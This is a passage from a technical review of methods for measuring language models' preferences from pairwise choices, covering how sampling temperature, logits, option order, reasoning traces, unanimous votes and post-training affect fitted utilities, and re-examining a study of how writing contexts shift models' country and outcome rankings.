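A second theorem covers options that the chooser has never compared directly, assuming the noise is symmetric. If the chooser picks C over A slowly but C over B quickly, C's lead over A is smaller, so A is better than B. The paper measures speed by the (1 − p)/p percentile of the response times for picks of C, where p is the probability that C wins. When C wins 80% of the time, that is the 25th percentile.

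The model behind these theorems suggests a way to tell a change in noise from a change in utility, although the theorems don't fix the unit of utility. Suppose that an answer takes 1/d seconds, where d is the size of the difference between the two options' utilities, including the noise at that moment. With a utility gap of 2 and a noise scale of 1, the median response time is 0.48 seconds. Doubling the noise or halving the utilities would lower the rate of choosing the higher-utility option from 88% to 73%. But doubling the noise reduces the median time to 0.37 seconds, because it creates larger differences, while halving the utilities raises it to 0.74 seconds. The test would fail if the context also changed the relation between difference and time. For example, if every answer took twice as long for a given difference, doubling the noise would also give a median of 0.74 seconds.

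This remedy doesn't carry over directly to language models. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word fragment it produces, however close the choice is, and the delay mostly depends on the servers. The nearest counterpart is the length of the reasoning before the answer. A researcher would first have to show that closer choices produce longer reasoning, and that the relation is the same in every context. Tasks that call for different styles of writing would probably change the length even when the choices were equally close.

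### Incentives

Effort could be another measure of utility. If a language model cared half as much about everything in one context, promising it a good outcome should motivate less effort there. If only its choices had become noisier, the promise might motivate as much effort as it does in other contexts.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such promises work at all. They first fitted Thurstone utilities to seven language models' choices between outcomes, which were policy proposals and numbers of lives saved among different religions, nationalities and animal species. The utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome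 if the model's work won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other.

Three other language models judged which piece of work was better, without seeing the promised outcomes. The work with the high-utility promise won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner (95% interval: 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of language model and task showed a reliable improvement.

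The tasks and judges were sensitive enough to detect better work. When Zhou and Ackerman added a direct appeal for effort to the prompt, the work won 76.8% of comparisons and was reliably better in 25 of the 28 combinations. When the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", the work won 61.2%. The sponsor also affected the models' work. When winning would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work from prompts with no sponsor.

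Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in choice experiments are not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a language model. The result may have other explanations, such as the models treating the competition as fictional, and their response to harmful causes may come from safety training rather than from weighing outcomes. Whatever the reason, promised outcomes had no detectable effect on the quality of these four kinds of writing, so researchers cannot test whether the effect shrinks from one context to another.

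## Where choice noise comes from in a language model

Researchers can only infer where choice noise comes from in people, but they can inspect part of the process in a language model, because software draws each answer at random from probabilities that the model computes. Other influences are harder to see, including the order of the options, any reasoning before the answer, the number of answers per pair and the model's training. Each can make choices look noisier or more decisive while the utilities stay the same, but some don't scale all the fitted utility gaps by the same factor.

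### Sampling temperature

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The software divides the logits by the temperature, τ, before converting them to probabilities. If the answer is a single token, A or B, then among valid answers

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)] / τ))

where ℓ is the logit. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with logits as the utilities and temperature as the noise scale. A logit gap of 2 gives 88% for A at a temperature of 1 and 73% at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks A.

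Changing the temperature scales the noise in every choice by the same known factor, so researchers can use it to check any method of separating noise from utility. They can ask the same questions at temperatures of 1 and 2 and see whether the method finds that noise doubled and nothing else changed. The Swait–Louviere test should estimate a scale factor close to 0.5, and at the 5% level it should reject equal preferences only about one time in twenty.

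The log odds between two answers (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) don't always equal their logit gap divided by the temperature τ. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p, so with p at 0.9 an answer with a 95% chance becomes certain. Alternative spellings can also change the log odds. If two tokens with equal logits both count as "A" and only one counts as "B", the log odds of A over B are the logit gap divided by τ, plus ln 2, which doesn't shrink as the temperature rises.

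Most published temperature checks use measures that stay the same when noise changes equally across all choices. Mazeika and colleagues report correlations above 0.99 between utilities fitted at different temperatures, and Trhlik and colleagues found nearly identical rankings. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, found no significant difference between a temperature of 0 and the developers' recommended settings for any of 11 language models. These results are evidence that the rankings hold across temperatures, but they don't show that the gaps between fitted utilities stayed the same size.

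Temperature does change a measure of strength. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tracked language models' political leanings at temperatures from 0 to 2, and the measured leanings weakened steadily as the temperature rose. They weakened much faster in Alibaba's Qwen models than in Google's Gemma models. Larger logit gaps in the Gemma models could explain the difference, since a gap of 10 between two answers gives the favored one a probability above 99% at temperatures of both 1 and 2. Each model's weights stayed the same throughout, so the weaker leaning at high temperatures doesn't mean that training had made the model's views more moderate.

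A little randomness can remain even without sampling. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), replaying 493 identical pairwise requests to a model called JEV produced the same winner 98.6% of the time, and the probabilities changed by about 0.012 on average.

### What the logits reveal

Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that sampling a token is exactly equivalent to a random utility model, in which the chooser adds noise to each logit and picks the largest total. The noise is the temperature τ times an independent draw from a standard Gumbel distribution, the extreme-value distribution behind the logit model in economics. This proof is the strongest basis for the idea that reading the logits might separate noise from utility when the noise comes from a known temperature.

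The proof starts with one token, i, and supposes that its draw is ε. A rival token j has a smaller total with probability

exp(−exp(−([ℓ(i) − ℓ(j)]/τ + ε)))

The draws are independent, so multiplying these probabilities over all the rivals gives the chance that i beats them all. Averaging over the possible values of ε then gives 1/K, the probability that the software uses, where K is the sum of exp([ℓ(j) − ℓ(i)]/τ) over all tokens j, including i.

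The proof concerns logits, and a further assumption connects them to utility. Buchanan and Foster write each logit as

ℓ(i) = κ × u(i) + ζ

ζ is the same for every token in a prompt, so it cancels when tokens are compared. The factor κ converts utility into logits and is assumed to be constant across prompts. The log odds of A over B are κ[u(A) − u(B)]/τ, so the noise scale in units of utility is τ/κ. The researcher knows τ but not κ. If κ halves when a language model writes for Reddit, every logit gap halves, just as it would if the utilities had halved.

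At a temperature of 1, the logit gap between two answers equals the log odds that unlimited sampling would reveal. Reading the gap directly avoids repeated questions and sampling error, but it still gives a fitted utility. A researcher could define utility as the logit, which makes κ equal to 1 everywhere. This definition assumes that choice probabilities set the unit of utility, and the logits provide no independent evidence for that assumption.

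Buchanan and Foster tested 12 language models on choices between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return r and standard deviation d, both in percent. They read logits from seven open-weight models and sampled answers from five proprietary ones. Their utility function is

u = r − β(r² + d²)

where β measures risk aversion. The estimate of β is a ratio of two fitted coefficients, so κ cancels from it. All 12 models were risk averse, with values of β from 0.0031 to 0.0114. The estimates of κ varied far more, from 0.039 to 1.482.

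The order of the models' preferences was fairly stable. Every model favored a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk in all the comparisons that tested this. When a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, it usually preferred the first to the third as well, in 86% to 100% of cases. Strength of preference was much less stable. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, which should not affect the odds between the original two. They scored the stability of those odds from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change:

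| Model | Share of consistent triples | Stability when a worse option is added | κ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.482 | 0.004 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.381 | 0.007 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.393 | 0.004 |

The stability score depends on scale, which complicates comparisons between models. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a change of about 2.7 in the log odds, and Llama 3.1's score of 0.920 to a change of about 0.16. Dividing each change by the model's κ converts it into percentage points of return, roughly 1.8 for Gemma and 4.2 for Llama. By that measure, the extra option disturbed Llama more.

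Rewording the question tests the assumption that κ is constant. The portfolios were the same in all three versions:

| Model | Original wording | Compact table | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | κ 1.48, β 0.0045 | κ 1.16, β 0.0044 | κ 1.47, β 0.0050 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | κ 0.31, β 0.0031 | κ 0.33, β 0.0033 | κ 0.19, β 0.0036 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | κ 0.039, β 0.0091 | κ 0.020, β 0.0002 | κ 0.030, β 0.0058 |

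For Gemma 4, the compact table shrank the fitted gaps by about 22% but left risk aversion almost unchanged. Either κ fell or all the utility differences between portfolios shrank, and it is impossible to tell which, even from exact logits. Llama's risk aversion nearly disappeared with the compact table, which is a relative utility change under the assumed utility function.

The fitted κ also depends on which pairs the researcher asks about. With randomly chosen pairs instead of pairs selected for statistical efficiency, κ rose by 7% to 47% in the seven open-weight models, while β changed by at most 12%. The efficient design favors pairs with large differences, so κ could rise under random selection if logit gaps level off as the differences grow. This dependence on the choice of pairs is another reason to ask about the same pairs in every context.

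### The order of the options

Language models often favor the option in a particular position, either first or second. Averaging the answers from both orders removes this advantage, but it also makes the utility gap between the options look smaller.

Suppose the true gap between A and B is g, and coming first adds b to an option's log odds. If L is the logistic curve, the average rate of choosing A is

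½ × [L(g + b) + L(g − b)]

With a gap of 1 and an order effect of 2, the model picks A 95% of the time when A comes first and 27% when it comes second. The average is 61%, which corresponds to an apparent gap of only 0.45.

For gaps close to zero, the size of the reduction follows from the slope of the logistic curve, which is L(b) × (1 − L(b)) at b and ¼ at zero. The apparent gap is therefore about 4 × L(b) × (1 − L(b)) times the true gap. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, write this factor as 1 − D², where D is the difference between the rates of choosing the first and second of two equally good options. An order effect of 2 gives 88% and 12%, so D is 0.76 and the factor is 0.42. Larger gaps shrink by a smaller proportion:

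| True gap | A chosen when first | A chosen when second | Average | Apparent gap | Apparent gap as a share of the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 0.45 | 45% |
| 2 | 98% | 50% | 74% | 1.05 | 53% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 88% | 94% | 2.74 | 68% |

An order effect therefore changes the ratios between utility gaps, whereas a common noise change rescales every gap by the same factor. If three outcomes have utilities of 5, 1 and 0, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the averaged rates gives about 3.4, 0.5 and 0. The upper gap is actually 4 times the lower one, but the fitted gap is about 6 times as large. If the order effect is present only in the Reddit context, the Swait–Louviere test can reject equal preferences even though no utility has changed.

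Order effects also make the temperature check unreliable. For the pair with a gap of 1 and an order effect of 2, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reduces the apparent gap only from 0.45 to 0.40, whereas it would halve the gap if there were no order effect. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 also reduces the apparent gap, to 0.23, because the model then follows position more reliably. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the first option, so each option is chosen 50% of the time on average across the two orders.

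When a model picks the same letter in both orders, Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Averaging both orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. But an additive order effect predicts the same pattern without exact indifference, because position decides the answer whenever the order effect exceeds the utility gap. With an order effect of 6 and a true gap of 1, the model picks the preferred option 50.3% of the time averaged over both orders, which makes the gap appear to be about 0.01.

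Position decides many answers. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs in which language models chose between texts, and position decided 40% of the items in the median run. In Buchanan and Foster's study, the open-weight models picked the same slot in both orders for none of the pairs where one portfolio was clearly better, 14% of the pairs that traded return against risk, and 42% of the pairs with nearly equal fitted utilities.

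A researcher can avoid the shrinkage by averaging log odds instead of percentages. In the example, A's log odds are 3 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second, and their average is the true gap of 1. Buchanan and Foster correct their logits this way, and *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) proves that averaging log-probabilities over rotations of the options works for any number of options. Both corrections assume that position adds a fixed amount. With sampled answers, unanimous results have infinite log odds, so it is easier to record which option came first in each question and estimate b along with the utilities. *DIAL* (2026) gives conditions under which a model can separate b from the utilities, and showing a pair in both orders is enough when the outcomes are connected.

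Liu and colleagues tested their formula on language models used as judges by reanalysing 65,208 verdicts from the data behind Xu and colleagues' judge-aware ranking. Among the eight judges whose sensitivities had differed widely in that ranking, those that favoured the first or second position most strongly had the lowest sensitivities (rank correlation −0.98). Much of the apparent difference in consistency may therefore have come from position bias.

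In a test on separate data, including position in the fit raised the sensitivities of 14 of 15 judges. Meta's Llama-4-Scout rose from 0.36 to 0.67. The reductions across judges closely matched 1 − D², with a correlation of 0.99 between the logarithms of the observed and predicted values. Averaging both orders left Llama-4-Scout at 54% of its corrected sensitivity and the median judge at 93%, so the problem is severe only for some models.

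Assuming a single order effect per model may still be too simple. In *JEV versus LLMs*, the same model favored the second option in one study and showed almost no average bias in another. Buchanan and Foster estimated that Qwen 3 (8B) favored the first option in one set of portfolio pairs and the second in another. Researchers who compare contexts should therefore let the order effect differ by context and check whether it also varies with the outcomes.

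### Reasoning before the answer

When a language model writes out its reasoning, the final choice depends on which of many possible texts, or traces, it happens to produce. The probability of choosing A is an average over them:

P(A) = sum over traces of P(trace) × P(A given the trace)

Much of the randomness then lies in the reasoning trace. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that traces usually end by stating a conclusion that determines the final choice. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) asked a vision-language model to reason and answer repeatedly on 200 questions, with its earlier reasoning and answers kept in the conversation. After one round, the probability of the answer was close to 1. The paper argues that a single trace has a similar but weaker effect.

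Suppose 73% of reasoning traces end in favor of A and the rest in favor of B, and the final logits always favor the option the trace reached by a gap of 8. The logits after any one trace would make the choice look nearly certain, although the model picks A only 73% of the time overall. Doubling the temperature for the final token alone would lower that rate only to 72%. If the model instead answered in one token, with the same initial rate, doubling the temperature would lower it to 62%.

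Temperature usually applies to every token, so it also changes which traces the model writes. Suppose the model chooses A only if its trace takes the more likely of two directions at each of two points, both with a logit gap of 1.5. At a temperature of 1, the probability of doing so is 82% at each point, so the model chooses A 67% of the time. At a temperature of 2, the probability falls to 68% at each point, so the model chooses A only 46% of the time. The majority choice switches from A to B, which no common noise change can cause. Although temperature still divides each logit gap by a known number, it no longer divides the log odds of the final answer by that number.

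*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) describes a way to locate the randomness within a reasoning trace. The researcher samples many independent continuations from several points in the trace and records how often each final answer occurs. In a preference study, this could show whether a choice was still open when the model began to reason or had become almost certain after the first sentence.

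Reasoning often doesn't change a model's majority choice, but it can have a much larger effect on the strength of the preference. In *GYROval*, answers with and without reasoning agreed on 90% to 97% of items, depending on the language model. Buchanan and Foster asked four open-weight models to explain their reasoning first, which multiplied the scale κ by 4.7 for Llama 3.1 (8B), 2.4 for Ministral 3, 2.0 for Qwen 3 (8B) and 1.04 for Gemma 2. Risk aversion nearly halved in Llama and Ministral and rose by about a quarter in the other two. The order effect grew in all four models, from 0.17 to 2.6 in Llama. A context that changes how a model reasons could therefore change its scale, relative utilities and order effect at the same time.

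A mixture of traces can also produce choices that no single set of utilities explains. If some traces focus on lives and others on cost, each kind may rank the outcomes consistently even though the combined choices are inconsistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested seven open-weight models for this inconsistency. If a chooser with one set of utilities and equal noise picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it should pick A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The models significantly violated this condition even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

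Unequal noise can cause the same violation. In the earlier example with unequal spreads, the chooser slightly favors A over B, yet it picks B over C 81% of the time and A over C only 62%. Cycles are harder to explain, because independent normal noise cannot create them, however unequal the spreads. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B produced one in a set of dilemmas about a runaway car. It usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of orderings can explain this cycle, though we can't tell from the choices whether the orderings correspond to different lines of reasoning.

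### Unanimous votes

If a language model picks A over B in all 20 answers, the choices give a lower limit for the utility gap but no upper limit. The lower limit is the gap at which the model would pick A all 20 times in 5% of cases. Solving p²⁰ = 0.05 gives a choice rate of 86%, so the gap exceeds about 1.8 with 95% confidence. Autenrieth's study of teaching scenarios had ten answers per pair, so a unanimous result there shows only that the gap exceeds about 1.05.

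If all n answers to an isolated pair agree, no finite utility gap fits best, so the estimate depends on regularisation, such as a penalty for large utilities. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) describes another form, which adds a small number, δ, of imaginary answers to each side of every pair. The fitted gap for the isolated pair is then ln((n + δ)/δ).

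| | 10 out of 10 | 20 out of 20 | 100 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit at 95% confidence | 1.05 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Fitted gap with δ = 1 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Fitted gap with δ = 0.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| Fitted gap with δ = 0.01 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 9.2 |

The same 20 answers can produce a fitted utility gap of 3.0 or 7.6, depending on the regularisation setting. Collecting more answers per pair also widens the gap, even if the model's behavior stays the same, so a context with more answers per pair can look less noisy. If most pairs are unanimous, the regularisation largely determines the scale of the fitted utilities.

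A single exception can also change the estimated gap a lot. With δ at 0.1, the estimate is 5.3 if all 20 answers agree and 2.9 if 19 do. A true gap of 4 produces 20 out of 20 about 70% of the time and 19 out of 20 about 25% of the time, so chance alone could make the preference appear to weaken by almost half between contexts.

If the model always picks A over B, comparisons with other outcomes can still make the estimated gap between them finite without regularisation. This happens, for example, if the model sometimes picks M over A and sometimes picks B over M. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) gives the exact condition, which the mathematician Lester Ford published in 1957. However the researcher divides the outcomes into two groups, the model must have picked something in each group over something in the other at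 least once. A finite, unique Bradley–Terry estimate exists if and only if this condition holds and the researcher has fixed the zero point.

The condition fails if an asteroid strike never wins a comparison, or if a group of outcomes always beats the rest. Wu and colleagues suggest analysing such groups separately. Butler and Whelan's *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* provides a graph-based check that also applies beyond the basic model.

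Glickman suggests choosing δ by asking what one win should imply about the next contest, or by testing which value best predicts held-out results. He warns that small or highly one-sided data sets may contain too little information for the second method. Refitting with several values of δ at least shows which gaps depend on it.

For one-token answers, raising the temperature can make unanimous results less common. A logit gap of 6 produces 20 unanimous answers 95% of the time at a temperature of 1, but only 8% of the time at a temperature of 3. The researcher can estimate the smaller gap at the higher temperature and multiply it by 3, provided the statistical model includes order effects and the service allows that temperature. Reading the logits directly avoids the problem of unanimous answers.

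### Training that sharpens answers

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and produce answers people prefer. This second stage, called post-training, can change how decisively the model answers. The evidence comes mainly from factual questions, where researchers can check calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a 70% probability, about 70% of them are correct.

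According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training but less so afterwards, even when they answer more questions correctly. One cause, described in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), is that the reward models that score answers during training often favor confident answers, correct or not.

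Suppose a model is right 73% of the time on a set of questions, and post-training raises the probability it gives its answers from 73% to 88% without making them more accurate. The logit gap has doubled from 1 to 2. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) notes that the usual correction is to divide all the logits by one number chosen to restore calibration. This treats post-training as having reduced noise by the same factor on every question. Choices between outcomes have no correct answers to calibrate against, so researchers would have to assume that the divisor found on the questions also applies to those choices.

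Post-training also affects the consistency of longer answers about values. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) sampled ten answers per question at a temperature of 0.9, inferred value preferences from each and correlated them. The correlations generally rose after post-training, though OLMo-7B's stayed low. The rise could come from less noise around the same values or from stronger values.

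Buchanan and Foster changed the scale, κ, deliberately by training three copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) to choose portfolios with the same very low risk aversion but target κ values of 1, 2 and 4. The fitted values were 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991. As κ rose, the stability score for adding a worse option fell, from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.50, corresponding to changes in the log odds of roughly 0.1, 0.3 and 1.1. A larger scale lowers this score automatically, but the changes grew faster than κ. At a temperature of 1, the fitted utilities would make the third copy seem to care roughly four times as much as the first about the same differences in return, although both were trained toward the same trade-off between return and risk.

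## What the studies of context effects in language models show

A writing task can change a language model's reasoning, order effect and noise at the same time. Trhlik and colleagues collected more than 1.2 million choices to find out whether the task also changes what the model prefers. They tested Meta's Llama 8B and 70B, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model made choices in five contexts: neutral, news, Reddit, school and vlog.

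In the first of two experiments, the models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were matters of taste: which country has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people or a more interesting culture. The other two, which country is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy, can be checked against published figures. In each context, each model compared every pair 20 times in each order. In the second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, such as a nuclear war, receiving $100 or saving 100 bees, and answered ten times per pair in each order. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that published preferences and exchange rates describe a model in one context and are not fixed properties of it.

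### What the country test detects

The main result for countries comes from 300 comparisons, each between one model's answers to the same question in two contexts. The answers differed significantly in 111 of them (37%). For Llama 70B, the only model in the control experiments, they differed significantly in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Rewording its prompts produced significant differences in 3 of 30 comparisons (10%), and changing its temperature did so in 8 of 150 (5%).

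At the 5% threshold used here, about 5% of cells should be significant by chance. The temperature result, 3 significant cells out of 30, is consistent with no effect, because chance would produce at least 3 about one time in five. Out of 300 cells, chance would produce only about 15 significant ones, so sampling error can't explain the 111 observed.

Whether a common noise change could explain the context effects depends on how the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test works. The test combines evidence from many small tables, here one for each pair of countries, with two contexts and two possible winners. For each pair, it calculates how many wins the first-listed country would have if the context made no difference and subtracts this from the actual number. It then adds up the differences for all 105 pairs, so shifts in opposite directions cancel.

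Extra noise lowers the first-listed country's win rate where it is the favorite and raises it where it is the underdog. Its effect on the total depends on how many favorites happen to be listed first. Suppose noise doubles, every favorite's win rate falls from 88% to 73%, and each pair has 16 usable votes per context:

| Pairs in which the favorite is listed first | Average test statistic (significant beyond ±1.96) | Chance of a significant result |
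|---|---|---|
| 53 of 105 | 0.1 | 5% |
| 59 of 105 | 1.4 | 27% |
| 105 of 105 | 11 | Almost 100% |

The middle row is realistic, since the first-listed country wins 59 of the 105 pairs in Claude's answers about life expectancy if the countries are in alphabetical order. A change in noise alone could therefore make far more than 5% of cells significant. The test can also miss real changes in preference. If a model came to like Indonesia less, the effects would largely cancel across its pairs, because seven of the other countries come before it in the alphabet and seven after. The same change for Australia, which comes first, would add up across all 14 of its pairs.

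### Signs that the noise did change

Before running the test, Trhlik and colleagues matched each answer with one from the reverse order and kept only the pairs of answers that named the same country. This filter removes an additive order effect exactly. If the log odds of choosing A are g + b when A comes first and g − b when it comes second, then

P(A both times) / P(B both times) = exp(g + b) × exp(g − b) = exp(2g)

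The order effect b cancels and the gap doubles. Any noise in the gap remains, so a change in noise can still affect the test after filtering.

The share of answers that survive the filter is informative in itself, because it falls when choices move towards 50% or when the order effect grows. These shares follow from the counts in the paper's appendix:

| Model | Neutral | News | Reddit | School | Vlog |
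|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 79% | 74% | 73% | 77% | 75% |
| Llama 70B | 84% | 83% | 79% | 82% | 80% |
| Qwen3 30B | 79% | 69% | 69% | 67% | 67% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 76% | 73% | 70% | 75% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 89% | 72% | 89% | 90% |

All five models were most consistent in the neutral context, and four were least consistent when writing for Reddit. Halving all of Claude's fitted gaps would produce about the same drop as the one observed, from 92% to 72%, assuming for simplicity that all pairs have the same gap and there is no order effect. This is strong evidence that the contexts differ in more than the ranking of countries, but we can't tell from it whether noise grew, preferences weakened or the order effect increased.

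The temperature experiment is the closest the study comes to deliberately changing the noise, and its results are evidence against noise as the main explanation for the differences between contexts in Llama 70B. If sampling randomness caused these differences, they should fade at lower temperatures. Instead, the number of significant cells rose from 22 at a temperature of 1 to between 25 and 31 at temperatures from 0.2 to 0.8. However, a context could still add noise that temperature doesn't control, for instance by making the model's reasoning more varied.

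A writing task shouldn't change a model's answer about which country has the higher life expectancy, yet 31% of the cells for the two factual questions were significant, compared with 40% for the questions of taste. For Claude, the rate was higher for the factual questions (14 of 20 cells) than for the questions of taste (19 of 40). Many of the significant cells may therefore have nothing to do with values.

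In 104 of the 105 country pairs for the life expectancy question, Claude's consistent answers all named the same one of the two countries, whatever the context. Unanimous pairs add nothing to the test, so all six significant cells for this question depend on one comparison, Saudi Arabia against the United States. With a single pair, a change in noise is indistinguishable from a change in the underlying gap unless the majority answer switches.

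In a second test, Trhlik and colleagues ranked the countries separately in each of the 20 repeats and compared the ranks between pairs of contexts. They found that 76.7% of the combinations of country and question changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. A common noise change can affect this test too, because noise pulls the ranks in single repeats towards the middle. In the running example with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, A wins both its comparisons in 64% of single rounds, but only 46% after the noise doubles.

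The second test does show that context matters more than wording. In Llama 70B, 35.6% of the individual comparisons were significant between contexts and 8.9% between wordings. The ratio is smaller, at 75.6% to 34.4%, when we count the combinations of country and question with at least one significant result. That count favors context, because each combination had ten chances to be significant between contexts and only five between wordings. The controls also used just one alternative wording per context.

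### The case that the shifts are structured

The strongest evidence for a real change in preferences is the direction of the shifts. An earlier audit by Kerche, Zook and Graham concluded that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini systematically favors the Global North. Trhlik and colleagues measured this bias as the average rank of the eight southern countries minus that of the seven northern ones. This difference is 7.5 if every northern country ranks above every southern one, and 0 if neither group is favored. It varied between contexts by an average of 1.9 places on questions of taste and 0.4 on factual questions.

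Every model leaned further towards the South than its own average when writing a vlog script, and further towards the North in the neutral context. In Llama 70B, the gap between North and South fell from 2.68 in the neutral context to 0.67 in the vlog. Noise could produce that pattern if ranks come from single repeats, because it pulls any gap towards 0.

But Qwen, Mistral and Claude favored the South on questions of taste, so extra noise should have moved them towards the North. Instead, they moved further towards the South in the vlog context. A change in noise that is the same for all countries can't explain this. Noise that changes differently for northern and southern countries could in principle, but the difference would have to follow the same pattern in all five models. A change in relative preferences is a simpler explanation.

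Trhlik and colleagues give several other reasons to think the shifts are structured rather than random. The shifts appear in models from three countries and with two kinds of architecture. Pairs of contexts that include Reddit produce 39% larger rank shifts in the outcome experiment than pairs that don't. The reasoning also differs by context, as the winner tends to appear around the middle of news articles but in the final third of neutral and vlog texts.

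The Reddit figure is less convincing than the direction of the North–South shifts, because noise makes estimated ranks less stable and Reddit was usually the least consistent context for countries. But noise can't easily explain the whole figure. About 26% of the rank comparisons involving Reddit were significant, compared with 19% of the others, and extra noise alone should make real differences harder to detect.

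The prompts differ in task as well as genre, since the model has to argue its position for Reddit but write an analysis for school. A structured shift could therefore come from the style of argument, or from the model's guess about what the reader expects. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate such guesses from changes in the model's own preferences.

### Rankings of the 50 outcomes

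The ranking of outcomes was similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. Still, on average across the five models, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The average move of 2.5 places hardly affects the correlation because the outcomes range so widely, from a cure for Alzheimer's disease to nuclear war.

An outcome counts toward the 60.8% if any of its ten comparisons between contexts was significant. About 548 of the 2,500 individual comparisons (21.9%) were significant. The study's correction should keep false positives to about 5% of these, or around 27. Chance therefore explains few of the individual results, but it could explain a larger share of the outcomes that count as changed because only one comparison was significant.

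These rank changes are better evidence than the country tests. They come from comparing utilities fitted to all the votes in each context, and a noise change shared by all outcomes leaves their true order intact. The researchers also asked about every pair equally often, which avoided the distortions of an adaptive design. Unequal noise remains possible, because their model gives each outcome its own spread and assumes that the spreads are independent. The significance test resamples votes under one wording, so it can't show that the same outcomes would move under a paraphrase.

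Trhlik and colleagues found the most instability in animal welfare, human life and self-preservation, and suggest that context matters most where objective grounding is weakest. Another possible explanation is the spacing of the outcomes. Fourteen of the 50 outcomes describe one death averted or one healthy year of life added in each of seven regions. Their utilities are probably close together, so small shifts can change many ranks. The world events include a nuclear war and a nuclear disarmament treaty, which are unlikely to swap places. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge this uneven spacing in their appendix.

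When several outcomes have similar utilities, a change in the utility of one other outcome can also reverse its ranking against many of them. When Claude wrote a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of the seven regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in the vlog context and for none in the other contexts. These differences could all come from a change in the utility of the AI outcome, rather than from separate changes in how Claude valued preventing a death in each region.

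The evidence on self-preservation is limited. That group has only four outcomes, and three of the five models ranked them in the same order in every context. The lowest correlation, 0.40 in Mistral, corresponds to one outcome moving two places.

When Claude wrote for Reddit, it ranked debts much higher than in other contexts, and the correlation between its rankings of sums of money fell as low as 0.60. This result is hard to attribute to noise or spacing. More noise would have made Claude prefer gains to debts less reliably, but it would not have raised the debts in the ranking.

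### Exchange rates measured from "no change"

Trhlik and colleagues define an exchange rate as the absolute value of one outcome's fitted utility divided by another's, whereas Mazeika and colleagues used quantities of goods. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues compare the largest rate across the five contexts with the smallest. The median result for each model ranged from 1.69 in Llama 8B to 3.68 in Claude, with an average of 2.47.

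The paper explains how it fixes the zero point of utility but not how it fixes the unit, or what limits the spread of each outcome. The unit doesn't matter here. Because "no change" is at 0, dividing two utilities gives a ratio of two gaps:

u(A) / u(M) = [u(A) − u(no change)] / [u(M) − u(no change)]

A noise change common to both outcomes cancels out of this ratio, but a change in the value of "no change" alters it. If A is worth 2 more than "no change" and M is worth 1 more, the ratio is 2. If "no change" then gains 0.5, the ratio becomes 1.5/0.5, or 3, although the model values A and M as before. All 1,176 exchange rates depend on this reference outcome.

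The appendix contains evidence that the reference moved, since Mistral strongly disfavored the status quo when writing for Reddit. Mistral also had some of the largest shifts in exchange rates, with a quarter of its pairs varying by a factor of 10.9 or more. Measuring every gap from several other outcomes in turn could show whether the reference moved.

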